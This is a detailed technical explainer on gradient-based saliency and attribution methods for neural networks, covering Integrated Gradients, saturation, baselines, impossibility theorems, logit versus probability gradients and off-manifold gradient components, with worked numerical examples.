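Many functions are nearly flat in places. A steep sigmoid such as 1/(1 + exp(−20(x − 0.5))) has a slope of 5 at x = 0.5 but only 0.0009 at x = 1. Yet lowering x from 1 to 0 takes the output from almost 1 to almost 0. Researchers call this levelling off saturation, and it makes the gradient nearly zero even though the feature matters.

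The softmax function saturates in the same way. The gradient of the probability of class k is

∇Pₖ = Pₖ · (∇Sₖ − Σⱼ Pⱼ∇Sⱼ)

With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p simplifies to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the gradient tends to be smallest for the images that the network classifies with the most confidence. The logit gradient does not have this factor, which is another reason to compute maps from logits.

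For a single image and two classes, the factor multiplies every pixel's score equally, so rescaling the map's brightness removes it. The factor still matters when someone compares or averages maps of different images, and in Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients from many points between the baseline and the input.

### Integrated Gradients on a function that levels off

Integrated Gradients was designed with saturation in mind. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient breaks this rule for the function

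f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second:

(2 − 0) · ∫₀¹ f′(2α) dα = 2 · ½ = 1

The Integrated Gradients score equals the rise in the output, as completeness requires. The same happens on smoother curves, such as 1 − exp(−5x), an example from Sarpong and Commey. Its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the full rise of 0.993.

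Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. If we count the slope at the kink as zero, the sum for f is 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so nonlinear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more points if they don't.

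Saturation in image classifiers looks different from this one-pixel example. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) followed the logit along the path for 2,500 photographs and three trained networks. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total rise. On average, the networks reached that point after 28% to 49% of the path, so the logit was nearly flat for much of it. Surprisingly, the flat stretch contributed 1.7 to 2.5 times as much to the map as the steep stretch, measured by the length of the vector of scores.

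This is possible because a logit can be flat along the path without being flat in every direction. Completeness only requires the scores from the last stretch to add up to a tenth of the rise, so large positive and negative scores can cancel. In these networks, the gradient stayed well above zero after the logit levelled off. It also pointed in a rather different direction, and the maps from the flat stretch looked noisier rather than blank.

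Miglani and colleagues suggest leaving out the flat stretch of the path. Their deletion test compares the effects of deleting high-scoring and low-scoring pixels. The omission raised the test score from 0.25 to 0.28 for one network and by less for the other two. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the input. They deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the baseline value, so the test may favour the part of the path closest to the baseline.

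The gradient for a feature that matters can also be zero along an entire straight path. Suppose the logit for the photograph of two wolves is max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9 describe how clearly each wolf is visible. On the straight path from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger, so the gradient for x₂ is zero throughout. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns 1 to the first wolf and 0 to the second, although the logit would still be 0.9 without the first. *IG2* (2024) uses a similar example to argue for a curved path that adapts to the network.

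Another solution is to switch the features from baseline to input one at a time and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, a term from game theory. For the two wolves they are 0.55 and 0.45. They are also complete, but the number of orders grows so fast that nobody can compute them exactly for the pixels of a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the minimum of two features, and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

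### A step defeats the integral

If a step function is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, its output rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Integrated Gradients still gives 0, because the slope is zero everywhere on the path except at x = 0.5, where it doesn't exist, and a single point adds nothing to an integral.

Completeness fails here because the fundamental theorem of calculus doesn't hold across a jump. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that the function must be continuous everywhere. It may have kinks, as *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes, so ReLU networks qualify. Continuity alone is not enough, since the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. ReLU networks can't behave this way because their steepness is bounded. For the step, the recommended check would at least expose the problem,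 because the scores add up to 0 however many points are used, while the output differs by 1.

SmoothGrad fails too, because zeros average to zero at any noise level. For continuous functions, averaging the gradients of noisy copies gives the gradient of the blurred function, but for a step these are two different things. Blurring the step with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a smooth curve with the slope

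φ((x − 0.5)/σ) / σ

where φ is the standard bell curve. At x = 1 the results are:

| Noise level σ | Average of the step's gradients | Gradient of the averaged step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.000015 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.19 |

The two columns differ because a few noisy copies fall just below the threshold. When x increases by a tiny amount h, nearly every copy's output stays the same, but a copy less than h below the threshold jumps from 0 to 1, so its change in output divided by h is 1/h. At a noise level of 0.5, this happens with a probability of about 0.48·h, so the average over all copies is about 0.48. As h shrinks, these jumps become rarer but each contributes more, which keeps the average the same. Taking each copy's gradient before averaging misses the jumps completely.

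The gradient of the averaged step is largest when the noise level equals the distance to the threshold, here 0.5. With much less noise, hardly any copies reach the threshold, and with much more, the averaged step becomes very gradual. So even a method that works for jumps gives a result that depends heavily on the noise level.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs alone

The most direct way to measure the effect of a jump is a finite difference, which compares the outputs at two points:

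[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

For the step at x = 1, this gives 0 with h = 0.1 and 0.83 with h = 0.6. It takes two evaluations per feature, which is 40 for a loan application with 20 features and 300,000 for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values.

A score-function estimate changes all the features at once. It uses the identity

∂F/∂xᵢ = average of f(x + ε) · εᵢ/σ²

where F is the blurred function and ε is Gaussian noise. To see why it holds, write F(x) as the average of f(u) over points u, with weights given by a bell curve centred on x. Moving x changes the weights but not the values f(u), so one only has to differentiate the weights. The derivative of a Gaussian weight with respect to its centre is the weight itself times (uᵢ − xᵢ)/σ². No derivative of f appears anywhere, so the formula works for trees and for classifiers that return only a label.

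The drawback is random error. Subtracting f(x) from every output doesn't change the estimate on average, because the noise averages zero. Only copies whose output differs from f(x) then contribute. For the step at x = 1 and a noise level of 0.5, about 16% of copies cross the threshold, and 50 copies give an estimate of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.17. At a noise level of 0.1, only one copy in 3.5 million crosses it, so an estimate from 50 copies will almost certainly be exactly zero. The error is much larger for large images. Even for a linear classifier with 150,000 inputs, the error after 150,000 noisy copies is about as large as the gradient itself.

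A surrogate gradient, such as the straight-through estimator, needs only one backward pass, but its value depends on the slope chosen to replace the jump. At x = 1, the straight-through estimator gives the step a slope of 1, a sigmoid with steepness 5 gives 0.35, and one with steepness 20 gives 0.0009. A surrogate can be good enough for training if it moves the weights in a useful direction, but that doesn't show that it measures how much a pixel matters. In a deep network, the backward pass also combines the surrogate's slopes with activations from the hard thresholds, and the result is generally not the gradient of any function.

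### Crediting the jumps directly

Trees need no estimates, because their jumps are at known places. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for lenders, who must give reasons for each credit decision under US law and often combine boosted trees with neural networks. The method follows the straight path from one applicant to another and lists every threshold that the path crosses. It assigns the whole jump at each crossing to the feature whose threshold is crossed, and it integrates the gradient as usual between crossings.

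Suppose a tree outputs 0 if x₁ is below 0.3. Otherwise it outputs 2 if x₂ is below 0.6, and 5 if x₂ is above 0.6. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output jumps by 2 when x₁ passes 0.3 and by 3 when x₂ passes 0.6. The scores (2, 3) add up to 5, so completeness holds again.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that the method splits the jump by Shapley values if the path crosses the thresholds of several features at once. A small change in a threshold can then change the scores a lot. Suppose the output is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both above 0.5. The path crosses both thresholds together, and each feature gets ½. If the threshold for x₁ is 0.49 instead, the path crosses it first, but the output doesn't change until x₂ passes 0.5, so x₂ gets all the credit.

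Replacing each jump with an ever steeper smooth curve and taking the limit gives the right answer when there is only one feature. Merrill and colleagues point out that with several features, different smooth curves can divide the credit differently. They prove that only their division satisfies their axioms, one of which is that the model's behaviour away from the path must not affect the scores. The proof covers only borders where a single feature crosses a fixed value. A network of hard thresholds usually has slanted borders, because each hidden unit compares a weighted sum of all the pixels with its threshold.

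### Choosing a baseline

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives 1 with a baseline of 0, 2 with a baseline of −1, and 0 with a baseline of 1.5, which lies on the same flat stretch as the input. Each score is the correct difference between the output at x = 2 and the output at that baseline. With many features, changing the baseline can even change the signs of the scores. Sarpong and Commey cite results in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline gave opposite signs for most features of the same input.

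Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a class score near zero and no visible signal, such as a black image. A low score isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can also score zero for "elephant", and the map would then show traces of the microscope. But a black baseline always gives black pixels an attribution of zero, which is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). They list several remedies, such as averaging the results for a black and a white baseline or using real training images as baselines. Averaging over many training images takes a lot of computation, however, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still calls the dependence on the baseline the method's most notable practical limitation.

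Others see baseline dependence as useful. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline makes clear which question the map answers, although it warns against baselines that could never occur, such as an average state that a physical system never enters. Sarpong and Commey think baseline dependence is a fault only if researchers fail to report their baseline or if they present the result as the only possible one. This seems right for a lender who wants to know why one applicant scored lower than another, because the other applicant is a natural baseline. It is less helpful for a photograph, which often has no obvious baseline.

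The axioms also don't single out Integrated Gradients as strongly as its inventors believed. They borrowed a cost-sharing theorem from economics and concluded that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy their axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem doesn't carry over, because it requires that costs never fall when demand rises, but increasing a pixel's value can lower a logit. The claim holds only with a further axiom about functions that never decrease.

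### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether maps survive a change in how the computer stores the image. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, but its first-layer biases make up for the shift m:

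w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Two networks whose input pixels differ by a constant shift give the same output for every digit and have the same input gradients. But gradient times input produced different maps for them, because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also produced different maps, since zero means black in one network and white in the other. Its maps matched when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both. But when the researchers shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried. They also designed a shift to make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat.

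Whether this counts against Integrated Gradients depends on what the baseline represents. If it represents a particular picture, one has to shift it together with the input. The difference between the two and all the gradients along the path then stay the same, so the map doesn't change under any shift. In the checkerboard experiment, the baseline was a uniform image, which no longer represented a black picture once the researchers had shifted the digits. The test is a fair warning against using a zero baseline without checking what picture it represents, but it doesn't show that every complete method is unreliable.

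### Why a map cannot be both local and complete

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argue that a local saliency map for a piecewise-linear network should depend only on the linear function that applies around the input, so two images in the same region should have the same map. They prove that, in general, no saliency map can have this property and also be complete, so a better baseline can't remove the conflict.

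They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. In the upper region, the output is always three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

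All three inputs lie in the same region, but x₂ looks more important at the first, equally important at the second and less important at the third. The path to each input passes through the lower region, where x₂ receives most of the credit. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but it is the right account for someone who wants to know how the output grew from 0 to its present value.

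The conflict arises because a linear function has a bias as well as one weight per feature, while a map with one score per feature has no score for the bias. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient times the input, summed over all the pixels, equals the logit exactly. With biases, this sum leaves out part of the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradients method assigns that part to the biases inside the network. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets 0 and the bias outside the ReLU gets 1. The method satisfies both requirements without a baseline, but its result is no longer a list of pixel scores, and attributing the output to a bias may not satisfy a reader who wants to know why the input mattered.

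### What completeness cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from a feature's attribution score how the model responds to a small change in that feature. For example, a user might want to know whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether a network reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution score depends only on its own function.

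The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about, which is almost always true of a black image. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing.

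A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and suppose the user wants to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. One model is f(x) = x. A second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x. Both models are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

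The saturation example is a third model of this kind. At x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives 1, although changing x slightly has no effect. If the user wants to know the effect of small changes, the gradient's value of 0 is correct and the Integrated Gradients value is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly describes the effect of changes that are small enough. How small they must be depends on the network, and if the output oscillates rapidly as the input changes, they may have to be too small to matter.

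A worst-case theorem doesn't show that typical networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores could predict the effect's direction, and whether they could predict unusually large effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient and SmoothGrad were sometimes much better on the five tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image test is harsh, because a single pixel has so little effect that very small changes to it didn't move the computed output at all. The test also provides little evidence about whether the maps find important regions.

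The theorem applies only to methods that are complete and linear, and only to questions about a limited range around the input, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as ruling out any method that meets a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't address how the output at the input differs from the output at the baseline, which is the question completeness was meant to answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers the result unsurprising because simple scores obviously can't describe a highly nonlinear model. This understates the result, since the falling model above consists of only two straight lines. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves its own impossibility result for simple functions with a group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

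If two features are nearly copies of each other, equally good models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no single ranking of the two features can then be faithful to all these models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitably changed inputs. If the model's maximum steepness is known, they can calculate how many runs are enough. Suppose the output can change by at most as much as the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with 92% probability. A watermark of ten pixels that may change together requires roughly 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%, and the number of trials needed grows exponentially with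 the number of pixels.

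## Which parts of the gradient does training leave undetermined?

Two classifiers can make the same predictions and have different saliency maps. One reason is that the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients but not the predictions. The other is that training data cover only realistic inputs, while the gradient also describes how the classifier responds to unrealistic changes.

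### A term that the softmax cancels

Suppose a classifier has two input features, a and b, and two classes with the logits 2a and −2a. Adding 10b to both logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels:

exp(Sₖ + 10b) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + 10b) = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10), so a saliency map would show b as five times as important as a, although b has no effect on any prediction. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is (4, 0) in both cases.

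Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the term shared by all the logits can be any function of the input, so the gradient of a single logit can take any value without changing any of the probabilities. They conclude that this gradient alone is meaningless as an explanation of how the classifier tells classes apart. They suspect that it reflects what the network has learned about how typical an image is of its class.

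Training can't correct a term shared by all the logits, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so its derivative with respect to that term is zero. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) compares a standard photograph classifier with a copy that adds the same extra term to every logit. The term depends on the upper left corner of the image. Both networks give the same probabilities, but the copy's Grad-CAM maps highlight that corner when computed from the logits, whether the photograph shows a football or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities are the same for both networks.

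The problem can arise whenever software discards part of a network's output. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) considers networks that predict an angle by outputting a point in the plane. Moving the point directly away from the centre doesn't change the angle, so the proposed method removes that direction before computing the attribution.

### Probabilities, log-probabilities or differences

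The obvious remedy is to explain a quantity that the shared term doesn't affect, such as the logarithm of the class probability. Its gradient is

∇ log Pₖ = Σⱼ Pⱼ · (∇Sₖ − ∇Sⱼ)

and anything common to all logits cancels in each difference. Multiplying it by Pₖ gives the gradient of the probability, and Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, accordingly found almost identical Grad-CAM maps for the two. The maps differed only for a method that adds up gradients along a path, where Pₖ varies.

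These gradients compare class k with its rivals, each weighted by its probability. If a classifier gives "greyhound" 90%, "whippet" 9% and "teapot" 1%, the map mainly shows what distinguishes a greyhound from a whippet. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same formula for Grad-CAM and presents the comparison as an advantage, because the logit map for one class sometimes highlights an object of another class, and subtracting the other class's map removes that highlighting.

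The drawback is saturation. For the classifier with logits 2a and −2a, the derivatives with respect to a are:

| Value of a | Probability of the first class | Derivative of the probability | Derivative of the log-probability | Derivative of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 4 |

Taking the logarithm hardly helps for confident predictions, because the gradients are still small. Srinivas and Fleuret note that any noise left over from training can easily dominate them.

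Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, because the training loss depends on only the correct class's probability but on the logits of all the classes. For methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, they suggest using logits instead. This advice is awkward, since Grad-CAM on logits gave a misleading result in their football example.

Logit differences avoid both problems, but with a thousand classes one has to choose a rival. One can avoid this choice by using the log-odds, log(Pₖ / (1 − Pₖ)), whose gradient is

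Σⱼ Pⱼ/(1 − Pₖ) · (∇Sₖ − ∇Sⱼ), summed over the rivals j ≠ k

The weights on the rival classes now add up to 1 no matter how confident the classifier is. In the greyhound example, they are 0.9 for the whippet and 0.1 for the teapot.

### Directions that the data never test

The data may leave a gradient largely undetermined even when it has no shared term. Suppose a table lists each object's length in metres as a and in centimetres as b, so that b = 100a in every row. Then 2a and 502a − 5b are equal for every object, because 502a − 500a = 2a, and more data of the same kind could not show which function is right. But their gradients are (2, 0) and (502, −5). Only the metre column matters in the first gradient, while both columns matter in the second and work in opposite directions.

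The data do determine the response to a real change in length. One extra metre changes the input by u = (1, 100) and raises both functions by 2. Projecting a gradient g onto this direction means calculating

(g·u / u·u) · u

which gives about (0.0002, 0.02) for both functions. The remaining part of the gradient is free, since 2a + λ(100a − b) fits the data equally well for any number λ. Every further exact relation between the features would leave another number free. If the data fill a flat surface of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, a linear model has D − d free numbers.

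### How much of a map the data leave open

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a similar result for curved manifolds and nonlinear classifiers. Take a classifier output g and any target map h, which assigns D scores to each realistic input. Then there is another function G that equals g everywhere on the data manifold and has a gradient close to h there:

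mean squared error between ∇G(x) and h(x) ≤ d/D

Since the two functions agree on all realistic inputs, they have the same training and test loss. The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that the derivatives of g are bounded. It also rescales the gradient and the target so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The proof uses coordinates that fit the manifold. Near any realistic input, one can choose d coordinates t that run along the manifold and D − d coordinates n₁, n₂ and so on that lead away from it and are zero on it. Now define

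G(t, n) = g(t, 0) + v₁(t)·n₁ + v₂(t)·n₂ + …

On the manifold every n is zero, so G equals g. But the derivative of G with respect to n₁ is v₁, which can be anything. The function 502a − 5b has the same structure, because it equals 2a + 5(100a − b), and 100a − b is zero for all the data. A curved manifold may need many overlapping patches of such coordinates, so the proof blends the patches with smooth weights that add up to 1. All the patches agree with g on the manifold, so blending them doesn't change the values or the chosen derivatives there. The gradient then matches the target exactly in D − d coordinates and is off by at most 1 in each of the others, so the mean squared error is at most d/D.

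For 28 by 28 images of clothing, Anders and colleagues worked with 30 dimensions, so d/D is about 0.04. This bound holds in the coordinates of the proof, and the error can be larger in pixels. Suppose the data include each photograph at slightly different brightness levels. The sum of the gradient's entries is the logit's response to brightening all pixels equally, so the data determine this sum. An equivalent classifier therefore could not change a map with 0.5 at every pixel into one with −0.5 at every pixel, even if brightness were the manifold's only dimension. The theorem is best read to mean that the data leave nearly all directions free, but do not allow every possible map.

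The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that an ordinary network could compute such a function. But Anders and colleagues also found pairs of ordinary networks whose outputs on test images were nearly the same but whose saliency maps were completely different. The two networks in each pair differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Projection onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that the data determine, by projecting the gradient onto the tangent space of the data manifold. If two functions are equal on the manifold, they change equally along every path within it, so their projected gradients give the same saliency map.

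The tangent space is hard to find. For handwritten digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through an image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This works only if the neighbours are slight variations of the image, which wasn't the case for the photographs in CIFAR-10. For those, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and recorded how the rebuilt image changed when they changed the code slightly. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect larger photographs to be difficult and take a lot of computation. The projected maps of their paired networks looked similar again, and were less noisy than the original maps.

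Integrated Gradients poses a further problem because the path between a photograph and a black baseline passes through half-darkened images that may not lie on the manifold, and a point off the manifold has no tangent space. Anders and colleagues use the tangent space at the original image for the whole path. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the straight path with one that follows an estimated manifold. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes another variant that chooses the baseline so that the scores align with the tangent space.

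Even when the tangent space is known exactly, the projected scores depend on the units. In the example with two columns for length, the projection gives 0.0002 for metres and 0.02 for centimetres, so the centimetre column appears a hundred times as important. If both columns were in metres, the scores would be 1 and 1. The data determine that one extra metre raises the output by 2, but not how to split this effect between two columns that always change together, so the projection splits it by convention.

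### Which function training selects

Anders and colleagues write that training leaves the perpendicular part of the gradient undetermined, so that it is essentially random. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it only concerns what the data determine. Training also involves an architecture, starting weights and an optimiser, which together with the data select one function.

In a linear model of the length data, gradient descent changes the weights by the error signal times the input, so every update is a multiple of (1, 100), and the part of the starting weights perpendicular to (1, 100) never changes. Starting from (0, 0), training ends at about (0.0002, 0.02), which has no perpendicular part. Starting from (1, 0), it ends at about (1.0001, 0.01). The weights (502, −5) fit the data equally well, but training would reach them only if the starting weights already had a perpendicular part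 of about (502, −5), which small starting weights don't have.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a two-layer network if the data lie on a flat surface and only the first layer learns. Let r be the share of hidden units that are on, multiplied by the share of directions perpendicular to the data. With standard starting weights, the length of the gradient's perpendicular part is almost certainly between

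√(r/2) and √(2r)

If half the units are on and 80% of directions are perpendicular, that is between 0.45 and 0.89. The perpendicular part is random in this case, but its size is limited, and it would look like noise rather than a cat.

Engineers' choices also affect the size of the perpendicular part. Smaller starting weights make it proportionally smaller. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also reduces it. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinking only where the weights affect the loss, so after T steps with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the perpendicular part is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its initial size. Over 39,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.001 reduces it to 2% of its initial size, while a weight decay of 0.0001 reduces it only to 68%.

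Weight decay has the same effect on the shared term in the logits, the part that depends on the image but is common to all classes. Each unit in the last hidden layer has one weight for each class. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) proves that without weight decay, training on any data leaves the sum of these weights unchanged. If b were such a unit and its two weights initially summed to 20, they would still sum to 20 after training. With weight decay, the sum shrinks exponentially towards zero, and the shared term disappears with it. Kunin and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on small photographs, and the sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

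Even without weight decay, the shared term starts out small, because the average of 1,000 independent random weights is typically about 32 times smaller than a single weight. A network trained this way is therefore unlikely to have a large shared term by accident, although Srinivas and Fleuret are right that a logit's gradient could be anything. The argument doesn't apply exactly to optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately.

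The result for perpendicular directions is harder to apply to real image classifiers. Real data manifolds are curved, and a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so learning from realistic images also changes its response to unrealistic ones. The size of the perpendicular part of the gradient therefore has to be measured.

### Retraining with a different random seed

If chance determines much of the gradient, networks that differ only in their random starting weights should have different maps. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets and compared their gradients for the same inputs. On a small set of German credit applications, two networks' maps for the same applicant shared on average 1.4 of their five most important features. One network's maps for two different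 applicants shared 1.0, so the map depended on the network almost as much as on the applicant. But on census data used to predict income, two networks' maps for the same person shared 4.2 of the top five.

Leaving out one training example had less effect than changing the starting weights. In the credit data, the networks then shared 2.5 of the top five features. This fits the theory that much of the gradient comes from the starting weights. However, at least two of the 24 networks compared disagreed on the label for 57% of the credit applicants, so some of the differences between maps reflect differences in how the networks treat realistic inputs.

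Results for image classifiers conflict. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that logit gradients vary considerably with randomness in training, and that Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM can also give qualitatively different maps. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) concludes from its own benchmarks that random starting weights have little effect on the trained model's gradients. Both could be right if most of the variation comes from other random choices, such as the order of the training images.

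Black et al. and Woerl et al. both report that averaging the maps of several networks makes them more consistent. If the random parts of the maps are independent and average zero, averaging over 20 networks reduces them to about 22% of their size. But the averaged map describes the average of the 20 networks, and a bank that uses one of them to decide on loans would still need to explain that one.

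Two networks can also have different maps but decide in the same way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for models that make the same prediction from different features, and measures it by comparing the features with the highest scores. If the scores were logit gradients, the classifier with logits 2a and −2a and the one with 10b added to both would appear to have different bases, even though both decide by a alone.

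### When the undetermined part matters

The two functions of length, 2a and 502a − 5b, differ when an input breaks the relation between the columns. Suppose an object is one metre long, but a clerk types 1.1 in the metre column and leaves 100 in the centimetre column. The first function rises by 0.2 and the second by 50.2. Their original gradients predict both changes exactly, while the projected gradient predicts a rise of only 0.00002 for both. The projected map therefore doesn't show that a small typing error could change the second model's decision.

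The shared term in the logits cannot change a probability for any input, realistic or not, so there is little reason to keep it in a map meant to explain a prediction. Removing the perpendicular part, however, is safe only if the model will never receive inputs that differ from its training data in those directions.

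## Do trained networks' gradients point away from realistic inputs, and is that a fault?

In the clearest measurement so far, the part of a trained network's gradient that is perpendicular to the set of realistic inputs makes up about nine tenths of the gradient's squared length. Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault.

### Measuring the off-manifold part

Nobody knows the exact manifold of real images, so in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a dataset, MNIST32, with a known one. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits so that its decoder could turn a code of 10 numbers into a 32-by-32-pixel digit. Then they fed random codes into the decoder and labeled the resulting digits with another network. Every digit in MNIST32 therefore lies exactly on a 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space.

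The decoder also gives the tangent space. The derivatives of all the pixels with respect to any one of the 10 numbers form a tangent direction, and backpropagation through the decoder computes them exactly.

Bordt and colleagues project a map onto these directions and calculate

fraction in tangent space = ‖projected map‖ / ‖whole map‖

The fraction is 1 for a map that lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one perpendicular to it. For the classifier with the logit 3x₁ − x₂ and data on the line x₂ = x₁, the gradient is (3, −1) and its tangent part is (1, 1), so the fraction is √2/√10, or 0.45. A random map's squared length is spread evenly, on average, over all 1,024 directions, so about 10/1,024 of it falls in the tangent space and the fraction is about √(10/1,024), or 0.1.

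On MNIST32, they trained a small convolutional network to more than 99% accuracy. The tangent part's length was on average 0.31 of the whole for this network's gradient and 0.40 for gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for the gradient of a network trained to resist small input changes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the tangent and perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so roughly nine tenths (1 − 0.31²) of the standard gradient's squared length is off-manifold.

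That is still less than the off-manifold share of a random map, which would be 99%. On average, the network is about three times as sensitive to a tangent direction as to an off-manifold one. The off-manifold part is larger only because there are a hundred times as many off-manifold directions as tangent ones.

A theorem in Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, relates the nine tenths to the effect of noise on the output. When random noise is very faint, its off-manifold part causes a share of the mean squared change in the output equal to the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. Faint static on an MNIST32 digit would therefore affect this network's output mainly through changes that no digit in the dataset shows.

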